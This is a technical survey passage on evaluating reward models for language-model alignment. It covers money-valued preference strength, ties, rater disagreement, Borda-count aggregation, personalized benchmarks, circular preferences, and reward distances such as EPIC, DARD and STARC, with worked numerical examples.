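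The Bradley-Terry model infers strength of preference from ordinal data by assuming that a larger majority means a larger difference in quality. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the majorities are equal even though more is at stake in the medical case. The objection also applies to log loss and the Brier score, because a model can predict perfectly what share of raters prefers each answer and still fail to capture how much is at stake.

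In their view, rating scales don't solve the problem, because a score of 5 out of 5 doesn't mean five times as good as 1 out of 5. They instead asked five raters how many dollars they would pay to replace one answer with the other, since dollars have equal units and are familiar to everyone. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements. Raters reported that naming an amount took only 6 to 10% longer than picking an answer.

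Measuring preferences in money has its own sources of error. Raters didn't pay anything, and people often state larger amounts than they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which corrects for exaggeration if a rater inflates every amount by the same factor, but not if the exaggeration varies by topic. The division also removes any real differences in how much raters care. The theorem also concerns the developer's priorities, which may differ from what raters would pay for.

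They suggest lotteries as another method for future work. If a rater is indifferent between a certain small improvement and a 1% chance of a large one, the large improvement is worth 100 times as much. This assumes that people weigh small probabilities consistently.

To use the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum modified DPO so that the difference in implicit reward matches the stated amount as closely as possible, and called the result CDPO. Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. The published percentages imply that, in the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO was right in 32 and DPO in 4, while the rater was indifferent in the other 12. Amounts of money therefore carried useful information, although ordinal labels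 led to the same choice 88% of the time.

In a second experiment, which used another reward model as the ground truth, CDPO achieved 50% more reward than DPO. But CDPO's labels were the exact reward differences, without the noise in human judgements, so the 50% gain is closer to an upper limit on the benefit.

The third experiment trained language models on the human data, and it shows most clearly what plain accuracy can miss.

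| Measure on held-out data | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer chosen | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two models have nearly the same plain accuracy, but CDPO leads by about 4 points when accuracy is weighted by the stated amounts. That weighting favors CDPO, which learned from amounts of the same kind, but CDPO also leads by 3 points under Claude's weights, which is some independent support. Both models are close to chance on most rows and lose nearly all their Arena-Hard comparisons, so it is uncertain whether strong models would show the same pattern.

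These experiments support collecting the strength of preferences, but none compares money with a graded scale, so they don't establish that dollars are more reliable than the grades in HelpSteer2-Preference. Random errors in either kind of label would tend to average out over many pairs, but systematic errors, such as a habit of overvaluing polished prose, would not.

### Ties

A tie is a preference of zero strength. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option so that raters would look harder for differences. Even so, 22% of pairs had an average grade that rounded to zero, and the team excluded them from training and validation. Such an average can reflect disagreement rather than indifference. For example, two raters might find the first answer slightly better while a third finds the second slightly better.

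A test that leaves out ties, where people judge two answers equally good, can't show whether a reward model gives similar scores to similarly good answers. A model could score one of two equally good answers 4 points higher without lowering its accuracy. Log loss can include ties by counting each as half a win for each answer. The loss on a tie is then 0.69 if the model gives one answer a 50% chance of winning and 2.31 if it gives one a 99% chance.

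Researchers who evaluate machine-translation metrics, which are programs that score translations, face the same problem, because human raters often give two translations equal marks. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed a version of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for predicting ties:

$$\text{accuracy with ties} = \frac{\text{pairs ordered correctly} + \text{pairs tied in both rankings}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

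Most metrics produce scores with many decimal places, so two scores almost never tie. The proposal therefore includes "tie calibration", which counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The annual metrics competition at the Conference on Machine Translation adopted the method in 2023 for scoring individual passages.

Suppose people compare ten pairs of translations, prefer one translation in seven pairs, and call the other three ties. A metric orders six of the seven correctly. Without the ties, its accuracy is 6/7, or 86%. With them, it is 6/10, since the metric never predicts a tie. Now suppose score differences below a threshold count as ties, and the metric then predicts two of the three ties correctly but also calls one correctly ordered pair a tie. Its accuracy rises to 7/10. The same calculation would work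 for reward models. The threshold should come from separate data, because choosing it on the test pairs favors models with finely graded scores over judges that can only give whole numbers.

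## What should a measure do when people disagree?

When raters disagree, no model can match all of them, so the highest possible ranking accuracy is often well below 100%. Other measures test whether a model predicts how raters will split, or score it separately for each group or person. These measures need more data than accuracy does, and there is little evidence so far that they predict which reward model will lead to better answers.

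### How disagreement caps accuracy

Suppose each test label comes from one rater picked at random. If a share α of raters prefers the first answer, a model does best by always picking the majority's choice. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the average size of the majority:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(\alpha_i,\,1-\alpha_i)$$

If half the pairs divide raters 90 to 10 and the other half 60 to 40, a model can expect to predict an individual rater's choice at most 75% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores 72% has gained 22 of the 25 points available.

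Taking the majority vote of a small panel raises the ceiling, but the panel can still pick the less popular answer. The majority of three random raters picks the more popular answer 97% of the time on a 90/10 pair but only 65% on a 60/40 pair, which averages to a ceiling of 81%. Using five raters raises it to 84%.

A model can match single-rater labels more often than raters match one another, without having any special insight. If a share α of raters prefers one option in a pair, two random raters agree with probability α² + (1 − α)². This averages 67% on this test set, 8 points below the accuracy a model can reach. The 80% agreement in *LegalRewardBench* would allow an accuracy of up to 89% if every pair were equally contested.

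### How often raters disagree, and why

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual raters' labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose labels had been public only in combined form. They counted a pair of answers as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
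|---|---|---|
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Divided pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (weighted κ) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The share of divided pairs depends on the size of the panel. If 90% of people prefer one answer, a panel of four will still include at least one dissenter 34% of the time. The datasets also differ in method. MultiPref's raters compared the answers directly, whereas HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately and the team compared the scores.

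Three of the researchers classified the causes of disagreement by hand, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, a factor in 38% of divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting, unclear prompts, taste and factual errors were each a factor in 14% to 32%. The team concludes that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. That seems plausible, although the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (κ just under 0.6).

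Disagreement is also a problem in newer work on personalization. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among trained raters of personalized answers. The reward models in the study reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings, similar to that of strong language-model judges.

### Two populations with the same rater share

Suppose 70% of labels favor answer A over answer B. Each person might choose A 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always choose A while the other 30% always choose B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is 0.85 higher than B's in both cases, so a reward model with one score per answer can't distinguish between them.

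Asking the same person about each pair twice distinguishes the two populations, because people repeat their choice 58% of the time in the first and every time in the second. Asking a second person doesn't, because two random raters agree 58% of the time in both. The difference matters because always giving answer A does little harm if everyone is nearly indifferent, but in the divided population it gives 30% of users an answer they consistently reject. A system that correctly predicted each user's preference could satisfy everyone in that population.

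### What training does with hidden differences

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They write the value of answer $a$ in context $z$ as $u(a,z)$. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is the share of contexts in which $u(a,z)$ is larger than $u(b,z)$, with ties counting as half.

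They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the chance that $a$ beats $b$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the reward model can give any answer any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing among three colors. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

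| Color | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins under the Borda count, even though three of the five people like blue best. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue.

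In this example, the model with the lowest possible log loss doesn't have the highest accuracy. It ranks red first, then blue, then green, which matches 67% of individual votes. Putting blue first would match 73%, so a perfectly trained model gets a lower accuracy here than one that fits the votes less well. Red is still a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. The model's ranking also depends on green, the least popular option. Without green in the data, the model would rank blue first, because blue beats red by three votes to two.

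The Borda count can also rank answers differently from average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Suppose information about a grant for low-income students is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and minus one point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. The average benefit is 1.2 points, but four in five users prefer answers without the information, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. No algorithm can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. Ordinary training does recover it if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers.

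Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. It also provides a measure of how much hidden context matters:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of average scores across answers}}{\text{variance of average scores across answers} + \text{average variance within an answer}}$$

If the two variances are 4 and 1, $r^2$ is 0.8, and hidden context accounts for the other 20% of the variation. HH-RLHF contains some labels for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The $r^2$ was 0.89 with only the helpfulness labels, 0.77 with only the harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both, so the measure detected that the mixed labels followed different criteria. A second version of the method gave lower values in the same order (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), which suggests that $r^2$ is useful for comparing datasets but not as an absolute figure.

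The predicted range also had a practical benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring answers by the low end of their predicted range reduced this to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Detecting divided pairs

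Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. Ideally, a model would score two answers far apart when raters agree and close together when they don't. A model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores placed the answers 1.57 points apart on pairs where raters agreed and 1.22 points apart on pairs where they disagreed. Where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34 points.

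The team's proposed measure, Diverging ID AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen pair of answers that divides raters as more contested than a randomly chosen pair they agree on. Random guessing gives 0.5. For an ordinary reward model, a smaller gap between the two answers' scores counts as a prediction of more disagreement. The team's own models predict a distribution of scores for each answer and also use the spread of that distribution to predict disagreement.

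| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Predicted mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicted distribution of grades | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The mean-and-variance model is almost exactly as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, but only the mean-and-variance model detects disagreement better than chance. Training on every individual label didn't help the Bradley-Terry model detect disagreement, because a small gap between two responses' scores can mean either that people are indifferent or that they are divided. Even the best AUROC was only 0.65, which is too low to identify contested pairs reliably.

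Language-model judges also tend to name a winner when people disagree. On MultiPref, a judge did so in 73.8% of divided pairs, about as often as in pairs where raters agreed (73.1%). Zhang and colleagues then used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by such a judge. In 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. The team recommends removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This avoids penalizing a model for a reasonable refusal policy, but leaves its behavior on contested requests untested. Reporting results on those prompts separately would avoid both problems.

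### Shares, distributions and groups

Several other measures keep information that a single label discards.

| Measure | Data needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the rater share | Several raters per pair | How strongly people feel and who holds which view |
| Distance from the distribution of grades | Several graded judgements per pair | Who holds which view |
| Accuracy by group | Each rater's group and enough pairs per group | Disagreement within groups |
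| Accuracy by person | Rater identities and many labels per person | Views that a person's few labels don't reveal |
| Worst-group accuracy | The same as accuracy by group | Results for every other group |

The share of raters who prefer a response is a suitable target for log loss or the Brier score, but a small panel gives a poor estimate of it. If the true share is 70%, the share among four raters is typically off by about 23 percentage points, so even a model that predicts the true share exactly would appear to make large errors.

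Comparing distributions of grades can distinguish populations in which the same share of raters prefers each answer. In one population, 70% of raters might call the first answer slightly better and 30% might call the second slightly better. In another, the same proportions might say "much better". These grades are two steps apart on the scale used in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, so the distributions differ even though 70% of raters prefer the first answer in both populations.

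Accuracy by group shows whether a good average hides poor results for a minority. Suppose one group makes up 80% of users and another 20%, and they want opposite answers on 30% of pairs. A model that always matches the larger group's choices is 100% accurate for that group and 70% for the smaller one, for an average of 94%. A model that matches each group on half of the contested pairs is 85% accurate for both. Worst-group accuracy is higher for the second model, though its average is 9 points lower.

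This measure is unreliable when groups are small, because the lowest of many noisy results is usually low partly by chance. If true accuracy were 75% in each of ten groups, and each group had 50 pairs, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 66% on average.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses related training methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to improve results for the worst-off group. It notes that these methods make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but some of the links to voting theory still rest on preprints.

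### Do personal measures predict better answers?

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested reward models that adapt to individual users. They used these models for reward-guided decoding, which adds a multiple of the reward model's score to each candidate token's log-probability when choosing the next token. They measured how often this combined score was higher for the user's preferred answer.

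A reward model's accuracy for individual users only weakly predicted this result. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on a dataset of summaries and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, a dataset of people with varied preferences. Each comparison included only about eight methods, so these correlations are imprecise. On PRISM's full test split, a reward model shared by all users reached 64.5% accuracy, while the best personalized one reached 62.7%. New users had provided about 15 preferences each, which may be too few to learn from.

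Rezk and colleagues also compared generated titles for research papers with the titles the authors had written, using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. With a language model of 3 billion parameters, a shared reward model with 85.0% accuracy and a personalized one with 67.3% led to nearly identical scores, 45.1 and 45.2. Simply including relevant examples of the user's past choices in the prompt scored 46.8. Word overlap is a narrow test, since an author might like a title that shares few words with the original. The wrong title in each test pair also came from a different paper, so a reward model could often identify it by topic without using any information about the author.

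*Personalized RewardBench* is meant to isolate personal preference. For each of 2,830 users, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's stated requirements and another that deliberately ignored them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, though the answers that ignored the requirements scored somewhat lower. The best reward model accuracy in any subject area was 75.94%, compared with 98 to 99% for a model given the requirements. In the main test, the reward models weren't given the user's profile, so their scores largely measure how far personal requirements overlap with general ideas of a good answer. Adding the raw profile made accuracy worse.

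The downstream test used only six reward models, so a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation as high as the benchmark's 0.26 would occur about a third of the time, and one as high as its 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The researchers defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy figure is based on around 1,000 pairs. That many pairs makes the figures for these six models precise, but doesn't show that the same relationship would hold for others.

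The NDCG values of 0.918 and 0.927 mostly reflect that the benchmark ranked the best reward model, InternLM2-7B, first. The paper's version of NDCG gives 63 points for the best model, 31 for the next and 1 for the last. Random rankings average 0.70. Putting the best model first and shuffling the other five averages 0.94, slightly above the published values. A random ranking would put the best model first one time in six.

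InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy on the benchmark, about 54%, but came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. The policy trained with it scored 0.33 on the users' requirements, up from 0.14 before training. Two reward models with higher accuracy made the policy worse than it was before training. The results are compatible with either a useful link between accuracy and outcomes or no link at all.

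Better personal measures would still be useful. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) finds that a language model's candidate answers often include ones that suit a particular user. Choosing among the candidates with the evaluation metric itself gave better results as their number grew, but a leading reward model failed to find the suitable answers.

### Preferences that run in a circle

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example of circular preferences. One third of people prefer A to B and B to C, another third prefer B to C and C to A, and the rest prefer C to A and A to B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can reproduce the majority's choices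 only if those choices aren't circular.

Any strict ranking of these three answers gets at least one pair wrong and matches at most 56% of individual votes. A model that judges each pair separately could match 67%. If the data covers all three pairs equally, Bradley-Terry training gives the answers equal scores. If nobody compared A with C, the trained model would predict from the other two pairs that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only 33% do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that the learned reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

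Win rates can also form a cycle, even if everyone agrees about every answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes three policies that each produce answers of varying quality at random. The first produces answers of quality 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible comparisons, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five.

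It is unclear how common such circles are in people's judgements of AI answers. If three people ranked three answers at random, a circle would result 5.6% of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that, with three raters, a circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real preferences aren't random, though, and shared standards make circles less likely. According to *ELSPR* (2025), circles in language-model judges' preferences tend to arise when answers are nearly equal or each has a different strength. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a model that can represent circles, but its test data was built by switching criteria between comparisons. Measuring the rate among people would require several raters to compare every pair from a set of at least three answers, but ordinary datasets have only two answers per prompt.

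### The case for a single aggregate

A developer who releases one model for everyone has to combine people's preferences, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every preference-learning objective already does so implicitly. The Borda count is a respectable method because, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes, it never ranks an answer below one that everyone likes less. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

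Xiao and colleagues offer a more specific defense. If each pair has a single label or a majority-vote label, training gives the highest score to the answer that beats every other one, if there is one. In the color vote, blue beats both red and green, so majority labels put it first, and accuracy on those labels favors the same order.

The guarantee is weaker with a single label per pair, because it applies to the recorded labels, not the population. If a randomly chosen person decided each pair of colors, red would win both its comparisons 40% of the time and blue would win both 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, each color would win one comparison. Xiao and colleagues also show that standard RLHF does not meet their condition for representing different groups fairly.

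A single accuracy figure is easiest to defend when each label is the majority vote of a reasonably large panel. When individual labels are available, it takes little extra work to report the highest accuracy that disagreement allows, along with separate results for pairs people agreed on and pairs they didn't. Separate scores for groups or individuals require more data, which is worth collecting mainly when a developer can give different people different answers or needs to know whom a shared model serves badly.

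## Can a learned reward function be compared directly with the true one?

Researchers can measure how far a learned reward is from the true one without training a policy, if they know the true reward. The methods come from work on simulated robots and small artificial worlds, where a programmer writes the true reward and hides it from the learner. In these settings, a small distance limits regret, but only if the comparison covers the situations a trained policy will reach. Language-model developers seldom know the true reward, so they rarely use these distances.

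### Why raw differences mislead

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why subtracting one reward from the other fails as a comparison. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a huge difference but leaves every policy's rank unchanged. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close, yet maximizing one minimizes the other.

A less obvious problem arises when a policy takes many steps. At each step it is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, reaches a new state $s'$ and earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. It tries to maximize its return, the sum of these rewards, with each further step discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Programmers often add hints to speed up learning, such as points for getting closer to a goal. Potential-based shaping is a way of adding hints that leaves the best behavior unchanged. It gives each state a potential Φ and changes the reward to

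$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 1 at the start, 3 in a side room, 4 at a door and 0 at the goal, where the task ends. Going straight through the door adds 2.6 and then −4, for a discounted total of 2.6 − 3.6 = −1. Going through the side room first adds 1.7, 0.6 and −4, which also discounts to −1. On both routes the total is minus the starting point's potential, so shaping can't make one more attractive than the other.

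*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general reason, which is that the potential a policy gains on entering a state cancels when it leaves. Only the starting potential and a final term remain, and the final term vanishes over a long enough run. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this result with its converse, that no other change to a reward except shifting and positive rescaling preserves the best policies in every environment. A useful distance should therefore treat a shaped or rescaled reward as identical to the original.

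### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first distance with this property and called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step puts each reward in a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$ and subtracts both the average reward for leaving $s$ and the discounted overall average.

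The shaping cancels in an example with two equally likely states, potentials of 0 and 10, a true reward of zero everywhere and γ = 0.9. Shaping gives a reward of 9 for moving from the first state to the second. Rewards for transitions from the first state average 4.5, those from the second average −5.5, and the overall average is −0.5. The standard form of the reward for that move is 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0, which equals the true reward.

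The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so rescaling has no effect.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits regret. If a policy is optimal for the learned reward $R_B$, the true return it loses under $R_A$ is at most

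$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ is large if an optimal policy often makes transitions that are rare in the sample. The bound holds even in environments the researchers haven't seen, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99, a reward of size 1 and $K$ at its minimum of 1, the bound is 1,600 times the distance. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.125. For a uniform sample over 100 states and 4 actions, the guaranteed value of $K$ is 40,000.

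The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In PointMaze, a simulated agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in four ways, measured each one's distance from the true reward, and trained policies on them. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward used in training | Distance, random-policy sample | Distance, mixed sample | Return | Return with the wall moved |
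|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", written by hand | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

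The distance clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones. It is less informative about which of the good two is better, because the reward learned from preferences has the larger distance but gives the better result once the wall moves.

The team designed Mirage to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where its reward is higher than at the goal. A policy moving at random rarely finds the spot, so the distance measured on its moves is only 0.02, even though a policy trained on Mirage fails. An expert policy is even less likely to find it, because the spot isn't near the best path to the goal. The mixed sample combines moves from both policies. The expert's moves often lead around the wall and the random moves stray from the goal, so the sample covers more of the area and the distance rises to 0.40.

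### Keeping to realistic transitions

Because EPIC draws states independently, it asks for the reward of impossible transitions, such as a household robot jumping instantly across a room. A learned reward has seen nothing like this in training and may return an arbitrary number. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

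$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where $S'$ is a state reachable from $s$, and $S''$ a state reachable from $s'$. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are much closer together than in EPIC.

In a navigation task with bouncing balls, policies trained on a reward learned from labels did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. The learned reward's distance from the true one was 0.69 under EPIC and only 0.03 under DARD. In a task with a robot arm, a reward learned from labels led to a return of 82, and one learned from preferences led to a return of 33. The reward learned from preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels under EPIC (0.17 against 0.18), but further away under DARD (0.06 against 0.05). DARD ranked the two correctly, but the small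 gap gives little warning of such a large drop in return. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly where all nearby transitions have similar rewards, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

### Bounding regret from both sides

Under EPIC's bound, a small distance implies low regret, but regret can also be low when the distance is large. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance measure can rule this out in every environment. If every action leads to a random state, for example, all policies earn the same reward, so regret is zero however different the reward functions are.

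Standardized Reward Comparison (STARC) avoids this problem by measuring distance for one given environment. Skalse and colleagues require two properties. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π under the true reward $R_1$, and suppose the learned reward $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. A distance $d$ is sound if some constant $U$ guarantees

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

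A distance between reward functions is complete if some constant $L$ guarantees that at least one switch to a policy the learned reward scores at least as high loses at least $L$ times the distance times the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. A second constant, $U$, sets the upper limit on the loss from any such switch in the same way. With illustrative values of $U = 2$ and $L = 0.5$, a distance of 0.1 means that the worst such switch loses between 5% and 20% of that gap.

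A STARC distance takes three steps. The first removes shaping and another harmless change that EPIC leaves in. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, it makes no difference whether the rooms pay 4 and 0 or 2 each. One way to do this is to compute

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that some fixed policy, such as one acting at random, earns from state $s$. The second step divides the result by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two results. Skalse and colleagues prove that every distance built this way is sound and complete, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Any two sound and complete distances also agree up to constant factors.

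EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. Its own regret bound still holds, but it scales with the size of the reward, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards, generated in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the version of STARC above. Details that look minor can matter a great deal. Changing how the last two steps measure size raised STARC's correlation to 0.87, but one such change lowered the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.05.

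STARC distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In the robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite one. The estimates put the three rewards in the right order, but their values had no direct meaning. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) also object that computing $V^\pi$ can take nearly as much work as the policy training that these distances are meant to replace. Their distance modifies EPIC's standard form to handle samples that miss most transitions.

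### One prompt, one answer

The mathematics is much simpler for a chatbot that answers a prompt once. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the task then ends. For each prompt, shaping can only add the same constant to the reward of every answer, which doesn't affect which answer is best. *Poolwise* (2026) notes that this constant also leaves pairwise comparisons and best-of-N unchanged.

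If the policy picks answers at random, $V^\pi$ is the average score for the prompt, so STARC's first step subtracts that average. In the earlier example, the true qualities of answers A to D were 9, 8, 5 and 1, with an average of 5.75. Subtracting it gives 3.25, 2.25, −0.75 and −4.75. Dividing each number by the square root of the sum of their squares (6.22) gives 0.52, 0.36, −0.12 and −0.76. The same steps turn Model X's scores of 8, 9, 5 and 1 into 0.36, 0.52, −0.12 and −0.76. The straight-line distance between the two lists is 0.23, and half of that, 0.11, is the Pearson distance.

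| Model | Scores for A, B, C, D | Raw distance | Pearson distance | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled and shifted truth | 118, 116, 110, 102 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| X, swaps the top two | 8, 9, 5, 1 | 1.4 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| Perfect order, narrow gaps | 9.0, 8.9, 8.8, 8.7 | 8.6 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| Y, swaps the bottom two | 9, 8, 1, 5 | 5.7 | 0.45 | 6.0 |

The last column gives the largest drop in quality that switching policies could cause without lowering the model's average score. For example, model Y assigns the same average score to a policy that always gives D and one that gives A half the time and C the other half, although the first has a true average of 1 and the second has a true average of 7.

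The third model shows why a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee a distance of zero. On its scale, always giving B averages 8.9, and so does giving A two thirds of the time and D one third, but the true averages are 8 and 6.33. The model's distance is slightly larger than X's although its largest loss is slightly smaller, which is possible because the guarantees hold only up to constant factors.

These distances take into account every possible policy rather than only the one a developer will end up with. Y is by far the worst of the four here, but it picks the best answer in best-of-4, while X does not.

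### Pooling several prompts

Calculating one correlation over all the scores in a test set with many prompts can give a badly wrong result. Suppose there are two prompts with four answers each, and the answers' true qualities are 9, 8, 7 and 6 for an easy prompt and 4, 3, 2 and 1 for a hard one.

| Model | Scores, easy prompt | Scores, hard prompt | Pooled correlation | Pooled distance | Distance after centering |
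|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair right | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | −0.67 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Every pair wrong | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1 |

The first model orders the answers to each prompt perfectly, but it gives higher scores overall to the hard prompt, so pooling the prompts makes its scores look almost opposite to the true ones. The second has a ranking accuracy of zero but looks fairly good when pooled, because it gives higher scores to the easier prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average before pooling corrects both results.

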